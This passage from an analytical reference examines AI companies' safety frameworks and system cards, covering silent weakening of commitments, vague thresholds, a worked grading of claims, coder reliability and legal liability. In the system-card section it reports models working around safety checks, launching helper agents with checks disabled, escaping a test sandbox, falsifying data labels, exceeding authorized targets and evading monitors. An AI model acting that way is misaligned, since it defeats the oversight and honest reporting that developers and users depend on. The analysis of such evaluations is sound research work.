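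OpenAI's scores of 83% from Wang and colleagues and 33% from Stelling and colleagues are compatible because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any sufficient public sign of action on broad commitments, while Stelling and colleagues compared a policy document with standards from industries that have decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field.

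Their more important conclusion is that the commitments are so vague that it is difficult to predict what a company will decide, assess whether its planned response is adequate, or determine whether it has kept its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discussed pausing development. The companies did better at describing how they make decisions about development and release, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Readers of these frameworks can often learn who will decide on a release, but not what would make them decide against it.

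A company can score well without keeping its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they did the work, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

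Nobody seems to have rescored the frameworks on the same 65 criteria in 2026, so the results are partly out of date. Anthropic's score, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index used different criteria but covered some of the same promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so readers might want a more neutral count of what changed.

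### Changes that companies don't announce

Zhu provides such a count. The study covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where companies had promised to do so. Seven of them have published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and traced 710 commitments in these steps:

1. Find each commitment in the older version and its counterpart in the newer one.
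2. Record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Then look for commitments that are new.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is if it alters the commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, consequence, or what the company will disclose.
4. Read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and ask whether someone who read nothing else would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

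An AI model did the first round of coding under Zhu's rules, and no other person coded independently. The last step has three possible answers.

| Company | Old promise | New promise | The company's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Don't release a high-risk model | Deploy it with mitigations | States the change in almost those words | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partly announced |
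| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Use third-party evaluation at its own discretion | None of the changelog's twelve items mentions it | Silent |

Someone who read only Microsoft's account would know that the schedule had changed, but not whether the discussions had become more or less frequent. Because it is debatable whether that counts as telling the reader, Zhu calculates the "silent revision rate" in two ways:

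strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

For eight of the twelve pairs, the company gave some account of the changes. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 (34%) were partly announced and 118 were silent. A change was partly announced if the company mentioned the general topic without identifying the change. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, giving 252 ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes, giving 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

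The other four pairs are all revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them. These pairs have no silent revision rate because there is no account to compare the changes with. A ranking of companies by that rate would leave out xAI, even though it explained its changes the least.

The rate also depends on what is counted, as does the share of specific claims in a system card. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu did not compare these rates with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

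### Which way the promises moved

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

The companies were making new promises while loosening old ones. The 75% leaves out 173 commitments that they added, 57 of them in a single revision by Meta, so it doesn't mean that the frameworks are shrinking. If these additions counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up only about 48% of all material changes. That would probably be too generous, because an added promise to write a report doesn't make up for a deleted promise to pause.

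Companies also described the two kinds of change differently. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The difference runs in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs. By the lenient measure, the figures are 33% and 30%. So companies were about equally likely to omit weakenings and strengthenings, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more often vague about it, as Microsoft was about its schedule.

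Zhu does not infer intent from this. Changelog writers may describe the new things they have built in more detail because they are keen on them. A changelog organized by theme will also miss changes to individual promises within each theme, even if nobody decided to hide them. The pattern fits sociological accounts of organizations that display one thing and do another, but the study contains no evidence about what anyone at these companies was thinking.

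Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out fewer changes, while length was more weakly related to omissions. Across the eight pairs, the strict rate had a correlation of −0.58 with the number of items in the account and −0.24 with its length in words. Anthropic's account of its move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 runs to over 14,000 words but has only three items, and 58 of the 86 material changes (67%) were silent by the strict measure. Google DeepMind explained its version 3.1 in 358 words and six items, and its strict rate was 48%, the lowest of the eight.

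With eight data points, a correlation of −0.58 could be due to chance. Microsoft also listed six items and had the highest rate, 86%. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover, the correlation shrank to −0.13. The evidence that itemizing helps is therefore fairly weak, although it is plausible that a company is less likely to skip a change if it has to list each one separately.

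A redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every change between two versions, avoids the problem. Anthropic publishes redlines for many of its revisions, but didn't for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu checked one redline in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries of that revision fully identified only three. But a redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones. About 40% of the marked passages in this one were editorial, such as a new date, and readers had to work out for themselves whether two of the five changes made commitments stronger or weaker.

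### A threshold that lost its number

The most important promises are often about triggers, and Zhu found that revisions repeatedly removed the numbers from these. Google DeepMind's framework has a danger level for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached this level if it could cause, or had caused, AI progress to accelerate substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates." Version 3.0 measures the acceleration from "historical rates" and omits the "2x." In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions of danger levels.

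The old wording gave doubling only as an example ("e.g."), so it wasn't a firm cutoff. If progress had sped up by a factor of 1.8, Google DeepMind could have argued either way, but at a factor of 2.5 it would have had trouble denying that a model had reached the level. Under the new wording, it could argue that even 2.5 isn't "substantial," or choose a faster period of history for comparison.

The edit also narrowed the definition from a model that "can or has been used" to cause the acceleration to one that "has been used" to do so. Read literally, the old definition includes a model that could double the pace of research but that nobody has yet used, and the new one excludes it.

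Removing a numerical threshold from a safety commitment is not always a serious loss. Under an earlier version of its framework, xAI would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half of the time on a test called MASK. This rule was easy to check, but it would have allowed the company to deploy a model that lied 49% of the time on the test. In June 2026, xAI replaced the rule with general criteria for acceptable risk.

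### Duties to explain a revision

California and the European Union now regulate how companies revise these documents. As Zhu summarizes the rules, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, if they materially change it, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In the EU, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must give each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

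Zhu objects that a company can meet these duties without telling readers which promises changed. In its line about the schedule, Microsoft gives a reason, "to align with regulatory obligations," but doesn't say that the discussions could now be half as frequent. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, written for regulators, has a similar entry. In July 2026, the company recorded that it had revised its threshold for automated AI research to match its main policy. It didn't describe the new threshold in the changelog, and it had removed the earlier versions from its website, so readers couldn't compare versions.

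The strict rate of silence was 60% for the three revisions that companies completed before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it. That is too few revisions to show whether the law made a difference, but the rate did not fall.

Zhu proposes that companies be required to list every material change and its direction. This seems to require little work, since the people revising a framework presumably know what they are editing. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the list would have had 86 entries and been far shorter than the explanation the company published. A weakness of the proposal is that the company would decide which changes are material, though outsiders could check its list by comparing the two versions, as Zhu did.

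None of these duties stops a company from changing its promises. Anthropic says it will publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and record the differences. It could therefore drop an inconvenient promise without advance notice and still comply with the policy. A grader should note how much notice a company must give, because a promise it can withdraw the same day offers little protection.

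### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company meets it if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without much help from AI, and automation must plausibly be responsible for much of the increase.

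Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two ordinary years' progress in one year. If models normally improved by a factor of 9 per year, the doubled rate would be a factor of 81 per year, because gains multiply from one year to the next. Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

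Because the threshold lists alternatives joined by "or", a critic can refute the claim that Anthropic has not met it by establishing just one of them, for example by showing that progress has doubled because of AI. To refute the claim that Anthropic has met it, the critic would have to rule out every alternative, including that the company expects a doubling, and nobody outside Anthropic can show what it expects.

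In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expectation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording developed. In one amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This wording is odd because a company can meet the threshold by making a prediction. On November 9, the day before the declaration, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that the system card and the declaration can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

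There is little reason to suspect Anthropic of exaggerating here, since the declaration invites more scrutiny. Timing is the harder problem, because if the company had privately expected a doubling in August, the threshold would have been met then and no outsider could have known.

The declaration also leaves it unclear which duties now apply. The policy requires Anthropic to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes crosses the threshold. Yet Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold while judging that its newest released model had not. Read literally, the policy might not require this review until a later model crosses the threshold. The policy also lists work that Anthropic will do at this level, including security projects and complete logging of AI development, but gives no dates. A grader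 should record which of the alternatives a company relied on and which duties it accepts as a result.

The expectation clause is sensible as a safety measure, because a company that waited to observe AI progress doubling might start its precautions too late. Google DeepMind's revised threshold depends on what has already happened, so it is easier to check but gives no advance warning. Anthropic could get most of both benefits by publishing the forecast behind its decision, such as the score it expects on a named index by a given date. The precautions would still start early, and readers could later see whether the forecast was right.

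### The case for flexible wording

Companies have reasons to keep their commitments general. Anthropic writes in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. If a company commits to specific tests and they later become too easy, it is following a rule that no longer measures anything. Anthropic admits that flexibility has a drawback, since two people can disagree completely about what a good risk assessment looks like. It hopes its recommendations for the industry will become more specific over time.

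Stelling and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say loose wording may be appropriate when a framework mainly helps a company learn to manage risk, and that overly rigid commitments could even distort how the company assesses its risks. But they consider loose wording a defect when outsiders are supposed to hold the company to the framework. They think current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn, while regulators in California and the EU increasingly rely on them to hold companies to their commitments.

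Anthropic has also cited competition as a reason for changing its commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company's old policy had a binary trigger, under which it would stop training a model at a certain level unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this trigger with more flexible responses. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic argues in the revised policy that if careful developers paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace.

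Whether Anthropic broke a promise by making this change depends on what you think it had promised. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic argues that the company could always revise the policy, and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. They concede that it was easy to think the policy was more binding than that. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical response, many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe that Anthropic did break its commitments. Anthropic could have prevented much of this dispute by stating clearly, next to the pause promise, when it could withdraw that promise.

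The competition argument supports weaker promises but not vaguer ones. "We will pause for 60 days if two named competitors do the same" is a weak promise, but anyone could tell whether the company kept it. Anthropic now has a conditional promise of roughly this kind. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition is understandable, but Anthropic again judges whether it is met.

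The argument that the science is immature is stronger, but it applies to only some promises. Stelling and colleagues found that a company copying the best practice of its peers would score 28% on analyzing and evaluating risk, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this well. The same company would score 75% on governance, because practices such as audits, risk officers and board oversight have a long history in other industries, yet the median company scored 20%. Uncertainty about which test score is dangerous can explain why a threshold lacks a number, but not why a framework omits the names of the people who will review the decision or the date by which they will publish it.

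## A worked grading of current system cards and a check on its reliability

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card two days later. Newer cards exist, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but the September cards are easy to compare because they came out in the same week and both discuss whether a model might misbehave on its own initiative.

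The example below takes three claims on this subject from each company: a vague one, a precise one based on the company's own observations, and one about what an outside tester found. Using the same types for both keeps the selection from favoring either company. Two claims come from a launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and launch posts are usually less precise than system cards. The sample doesn't include Google.

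| Short name | Company | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Anthropic | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is now "low rather than very low" |
| 0.01% | Anthropic | In internal use, the model worked around safety checks, or launched helper agents with checks turned off, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" |
| Sandbox | Anthropic | A testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment for the test) and read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rates as "low severity" |
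| Most aligned | OpenAI | Astra is "our most aligned model" |
| 48% to 0% | OpenAI | On difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra did so in 0% of cases |
| Apollo | OpenAI | Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The next table scores each claim from 0 to 2 on the four specificity fields, falsification, and access. For falsification, a claim gets 1 if the company names a kind of evidence that would change its conclusion, and 2 if it also registered this in advance. Access is the verifiability score, from 0 for withheld evidence to 2 for public evidence.

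The grades are this reference's own, from a single reading, and neither company has commented on them. They cover only each claim and the sentences around it.

| Claim | Method | Quantity | Conditions | Outcome | Falsification | Access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Most aligned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
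| 48% to 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Apollo | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The totals don't rank the companies. Someone who picked different sentences from the same documents could easily have put Anthropic ahead.

### The scores another grader might change

Five of the 36 scores could reasonably go the other way. Two are quantity scores of 1 for percentages without a sample size. A generous grader could accept "monitored completions" as a base, even though Anthropic doesn't say in the summary how many there were.

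The table uses the stricter reading because the sample size can change what a percentage means. If OpenAI ran its test 20 times, a model that misbehaved in 14% of cases would still score 0% about one time in twenty. If it ran the test 2,000 times, the same would be true of a model that misbehaved in 0.15% of cases. Readers of the launch post can't tell which of these rates is closer to the truth.

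Another problem with the 0.01% figure is that it is a rate per completion. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds during a long task. If a task took 500 completions and the incidents were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean an incident in nearly 5% of tasks. If the incidents were clustered in a few tasks, the share of tasks affected would be much lower.

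The figure also includes only the incidents that Anthropic's monitoring caught. In the same summary, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and takes this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor." The outcome still scores 2, because someone could recount the logs and find a higher rate.

The sandbox claim gets 1 for quantity because Anthropic describes a single incident. A stricter grader would give it 0, since Anthropic doesn't state a number or say how many runs the partner did. One incident in ten runs would be much more worrying than one in ten thousand.

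Apollo's result gets 1 for access, and the sandbox incident gets 0, because OpenAI names its tester and Anthropic's summary doesn't. OpenAI also printed Apollo's warning about how little the low rates show, which suggests that Apollo was free to disagree. A grader who wanted to see the terms of Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI would still give Apollo's result a 0.

The last contested score is the single point for falsification, which went to one of the two vaguest claims in the table. Anthropic explained what led it to change its risk label, so readers know at least one kind of evidence that can change it. Another grader could object that explaining a past change doesn't tell readers what would change the label next.

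If all five scores went the other way, the three most precise claims would tie at 6 points, the sandbox claim would have 3, and the two vague ones would have 1 each. There would still be a gap between precise and vague claims, but the precise ones would lose their current order. A difference of one or two points on this sheet therefore means very little.

Some scores are low for reasons that are easy to miss. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Sol ran "without production safeguards," but doesn't make clear whether Astra did too. If Astra had its safeguards on, the test compared a protected model with an unprotected one. OpenAI could fix this by adding a few words.

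The claim "our most aligned model" can't be tested without a definition of "aligned," although a single older model that was better aligned would refute it. OpenAI offers the 48% to 0% result as "one way that we test this," which is some evidence for the claim. It still counts as a separate claim because it covers far more than one test.

### What separates "low" from "very low"

In July, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk." By September, it described the risk from its newest model as "low." Anthropic attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

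Anthropic's main measure of misbehavior, its automated behavioral audit, doesn't explain the change in risk label. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on the audit than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, its direct predecessor. The risk label got worse between the two Mythos models even though the audit score improved, so a reader who inferred the line between "low" and "very low" from the audit would get it backward.

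Anthropic's position could still be consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had thought there was a 99% chance that its models' risk of causing a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, and a 1% chance that it was 1 in 100. The average risk would be about 1 in 5,000. If the incidents raised that 1% to 10%, the average would rise to about 1 in 900. The most likely figure would still be 1 in 10,000, but the average risk would be more than five times as high as before.

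Greater uncertainty can justify raising a risk label, even if nothing suggests that the model has become worse. But "low rather than very low" could describe a 10% increase, a fivefold increase or a hundredfold one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the argument behind the label. It makes eight claims, most of them rated in words such as "unlikely" and "low." One is that severe misalignment running through a model's behavior without Anthropic's knowledge is "very unlikely." Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, rating such misalignment "unlikely" in two and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

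Whether those four add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%. Someone who started at even odds and treated the four as independent evidence would end up at about 3%. If all four drew on the same few observations, the estimate would stay close to 20%. "Very unlikely" seems to fit 3% but not 20%.

A grader who rescored the label with the risk report included would raise its method score, because the report sets out an argument that readers can challenge step by step, which is an advantage over the claim "our most aligned model."

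Anthropic could make the label much easier to check by giving a range of probabilities for each level. It might reasonably reply that nobody can estimate such a risk within a factor of ten, and that a number would look more scientific than it is. In that case, it could name events that would change the label, such as by committing to raise it above "low" if a model in internal use disabled its monitoring for a purpose of its own. Readers could then watch for those events without agreeing on a probability.

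### Average or weakest field

A grader with hundreds of claims will probably want one number for each. The table compares two ways to calculate it, the average and the lowest score, first for the four specificity fields and then for all six fields.

| Claim | Average of four | Lowest of four | Average of six | Lowest of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1.50 | 1 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
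| 48% to 0% | 1.25 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Sandbox | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Low risk | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Most aligned | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

Grading each claim by its lowest field score doesn't reverse the order here, but it creates many ties. With four fields, it ties the sandbox incident with "our most aligned model," because neither comes with a method. This is unfair to Anthropic, which reported a definite and unflattering event. With six fields, every claim has at least one zero, so the rule can't rank them.

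Other claims would rank differently by average score than by lowest score. A claim that scores 2-2-2-0 ranks above one that scores 1-1-1-1 by average (1.5 to 1) but below it by lowest score (0 to 1).

Grading a card by its lowest field score suits a reader who wants to rerun a test, since a single missing detail can make that impossible. The average is better for tracking whether a company's cards improve from year to year, because even small gains change it.

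### How much agreement is luck

If two people apply the same sheet to the same claims, some of their agreement will be luck. Two coders who labeled every claim "specific" or "vague" by tossing a coin would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of claims on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

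Suppose two coders grade 50 claims, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: specific | Coder B: vague | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: specific | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| Coder A: vague | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 38 of the 50 claims, so p₀ is 0.76. Coder A calls 54% of the claims specific and coder B calls 50% of them specific. By chance, both would say "specific" for 0.54 × 0.50 = 27% of claims and "vague" for 0.46 × 0.50 = 23%, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52, which means the coders' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

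These numbers are close to a real case, in which the two researchers who scored companies on their White House commitments agreed on 75.6% of their decisions. If each said yes about 53% of the time, the companies' average score, kappa would have been roughly 0.51.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the coders disagree on 12 of 50 claims, so Dₒ is 0.24. Of their 100 labels, 52 are "specific" and 48 are "vague." Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from these 100 differ, which is 2 × 52 × 48 / (100 × 99), or about 0.504. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.24 / 0.504, which is also 0.52.

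Alpha is more useful than kappa for the scoring sheet because it works with any number of coders, allows for missing scores and can take the order of the scores into account, for instance by counting a disagreement between 0 and 2 four times as much as one between 0 and 1. Krippendorff's usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The invented coders' alpha is well below that, even though 76% agreement sounds high.

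A high rate of agreement can also occur alongside a low alpha when almost every item gets the same label. In one of Zhu's checks, coders agreed 93% of the time on whether a change to a safety framework was material, but alpha was only 0.43. About 93% of the changes in that sample were material, so coders who guessed at random in those proportions would have agreed about 87% of the time. The same could happen with a system card whose claims are nearly all vague, so it makes sense to report both figures.

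### How reliable was the count of silent revisions?

The model that did the first round of coding in Zhu's study of safety frameworks belongs to Anthropic's Claude family, and Zhu corrected some of its work by hand. Zhu also ran three reliability checks, with the following alphas:

| Check | Material? | Direction | Announced, partly or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model codes all 710 rows three more times, and the runs are compared with each other | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
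| Fresh copies of the model code 249 disputed rows without seeing the earlier codes | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Two other Claude models code a sample of 50 rows | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 for both | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The coding of direction is fairly reliable. The coding of announcements is less so, and with the two other models its reliability falls below the minimum of 0.667. These estimates are very imprecise because only 33 rows in that sample involved the three-way choice. The 95% interval for one of them runs from 0.30 to 0.82, so the true reliability could be poor or quite good.

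Most of the disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. When Zhu merged those two categories and asked only whether the company had stayed silent, each of the two models agreed with the final codes on 94% of rows. But the alphas for this simpler question were 0.64 and 0.72, so one was still below the floor.

The main results barely depend on who did the coding. In the 50-row sample, Zhu coded 58% of changes as silent or only partly announced, and the two models coded 52% and 55% that way. Zhu coded 85% of changes as weakening a commitment, compared with 78% and 77% for the models. We can be fairly confident that most changes weakened a commitment, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

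One finding failed the checks. The three repeat runs agreed with each other much more than with Zhu, because they used the "partly announced" label far more often than Zhu did. Zhu therefore reread the 249 disputed rows, had them coded again and settled the remaining disagreements. This changed 125 announcement codes, 84 of them from "silent" to "partly announced".

Before these corrections, companies that explained a revision in an essay seemed to leave more changes unannounced than companies that published an itemized list. One test gave a p-value of 0.041, which many researchers would have reported as significant. After the corrections it was 0.10, and Zhu reports the difference as not established. Without the checks, the paper might have based advice to companies on a quirk of the coding.

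### What model coders are good for

A model's advantage is that it can repeat tedious work. Researchers spent eight minutes per claim discussing the GPT-5 card. At that rate, one pass through Zhu's 710 rows would take about 95 hours, and Zhu had a model make four full passes. Repeated runs also help expose unclear rules. If several copies of a model interpret the same instruction differently, or all interpret it differently from its author, the instruction probably needs rewriting.

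Agreement among copies of a model is poor evidence that the codes are correct, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes. In Zhu's third check, the two new models agreed with each other on announcements at an alpha of 0.79, but with Zhu's codes at only about 0.6. Both models may have misapplied the codebook in the same way, or Zhu's reading of it may have been unusual. A few independent human coders could help settle this, but the study had none. Zhu calls this the study's most consequential limitation and has released the sample and instructions so that others can code it.

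According to Zhu's summary, Gilardi and colleagues found that a model can match trained annotators' labels better than crowd workers do, but Pangakis and colleagues found that accuracy varies so much between tasks that researchers should check it against human labels each time. Grading safety claims is a new task, so it seems safer to check the model's grades against human ones.

A more awkward problem is that all of Zhu's model coders were made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. The two Anthropic revisions contain 165 of the 392 material changes (42%) for which a company gave some account. By the strict measure, 62% of Anthropic's changes were silent, compared with 66% for the other companies combined. These similar rates rule out gross favoritism by the coders only if the companies were about equally open, which nobody has independently established.

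Anthropic also has Claude review its safety documents. The Fable 5.1 card includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, and the August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. These reviews may well catch errors, but Anthropic trained the reviewer and decides what to publish, so outsiders shouldn't treat them as independent.

Researchers can test for this kind of bias fairly easily by having a model grade the same sentences three times, once with the real company's name, once with a competitor's and once with no name. If a sentence gets a better score when it is attributed to Anthropic than when it is attributed to OpenAI, the name is affecting the grade. A model might recognize a well-known sentence without the name, so it would help to include invented sentences too. Researchers could also use models from several developers, although models trained on similar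 text could still share a bias.

Companies could also tailor their cards to the grader. If OpenAI knew which model would score its next card, it could run drafts through that model and revise them until the scores went up. Some revisions would be real improvements, such as adding a sample size, but others might only add phrases that the model happens to score highly. Companies could game human coders too, but they couldn't test drafts on them as quickly or as often.

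For now, a sensible division of labor is for models to find and sort the claims, and for people to grade a random sample and review every score that supports a criticism of a named company.

### Fixed rules, blind coders and a right of reply

Several of the contested scores in the worked example come from gaps in the sheet, which doesn't specify whether a percentage without a sample size counts as having a base, or whether one incident counts as a number. A codebook should settle these questions before grading starts. For example, it could allow a quantity score of 2 only if the same passage gives the number of cases. It should also include worked examples, like the eleven sample codings in Zhu's codebook.

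New questions will still come up during coding. Zhu clarified six rules after the first round and then went back to the rows those clarifications affected. Changing a rule halfway through and applying it only to the remaining claims would subject the later companies to a different test.

At least two coders should grade each claim, or a large random sample, without seeing each other's scores. Hiding company names helps when the text doesn't give them away. Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many items, so Zhu would have needed about 130 three-way rows instead of 33 to do so.

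Researchers need to calculate agreement before the coders discuss their differences, because agreement reached through discussion doesn't show how clear the rules were. Ideally, a third person who didn't write the codebook and has no stake in the result then settles the remaining disputes and records a reason for each decision. Zhu acknowledges that one person in the study wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and made the final decisions. Publishing the codes from before and after adjudication, as Zhu partly does, lets readers see whether the decisions consistently favored one side.

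Companies should also get a chance to reply. The researchers who applied STREAM to three model reports asked the companies for comments before finalizing the scores. Zhu publishes first and promises to correct any code that a developer shows to be wrong. Asking first is better when a grade could damage a company's reputation, because a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original.

A company's reply to its grades needs limits, or it becomes a negotiation over the score. The company should be able to point to a passage the coders missed or to a factual mistake. It shouldn't be able to raise the score of a published sentence with evidence it still won't publish, although graders can print its explanation next to the score.

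The company may also respond by changing the document. According to its log for the Astra card, OpenAI added a note on September 22 explaining that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations (OpenAI, 2026). Graders should keep the old score with its date and add a new dated score. If a company reacts to a low grade by publishing the missing sample size, it deserves the higher score from that date.

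## How legal liability affects what developers write

Vague wording in a safety document may come from a company's lawyers rather than its safety team. In the United States, customers, investors and state officials can sue a company over a false statement, and a precise statement is much easier to prove false than a vague one. Courts often dismiss complaints about vague statements because they consider the statements puffery, praise too general for a reasonable person to rely on. A careful lawyer might therefore change "our monitors review every internal session" to "we have robust monitoring," even if the first version was true.

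### Where courts draw the line

*Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997) was a dispute between sellers of grass seed. A federal appeals court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but allowed a challenge to the claim "50% Less Mowing," because a test could contradict it.

Courts make a similar distinction when investors sue. JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, told investors that it had installed equipment to reduce pollution and had environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that the company already knew these measures were failing, and in 2014 a federal appeals court in New York let their suit go ahead. In 2019 the same court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna, which had said it had policies and procedures for complying with the law. Medicare regulators had found serious violations at Cigna, but the court considered its statements too generic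 for investors to rely on. If JinkoSolar had written only that it took pollution seriously, its investors would probably have had a much weaker case.

A vague claim can lose this protection if it appears next to a specific one. In 2000, another appeals court held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but that Papa John's had given the slogan a factual meaning by running it with ads that compared its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought. OpenAI's description of Astra as "our most aligned model" might be puffery by itself, but it is riskier when OpenAI supports it with a test result.

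Writing "we believe" only partly protects a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a securities filing can mislead investors if the company doesn't hold it, or if the company leaves out facts about its basis that investors would expect to know. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By analogy, a developer could be liable if it told investors it believed its safeguards were sufficient but didn't disclose that it had never tested them against skilled attackers.

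### State laws on safety statements

California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, also includes two bans on false or misleading statements. The first prohibits any developer of a frontier model, which the law defines by the computing power used in training, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about "catastrophic risk from its frontier models or its management of catastrophic risk." The second prohibits only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from making such a statement about their "implementation of, or compliance with," their own safety framework.

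Neither ban covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." A developer must meet both conditions. An engineer who honestly believed a result from an obviously broken test would meet the first but perhaps not the second.

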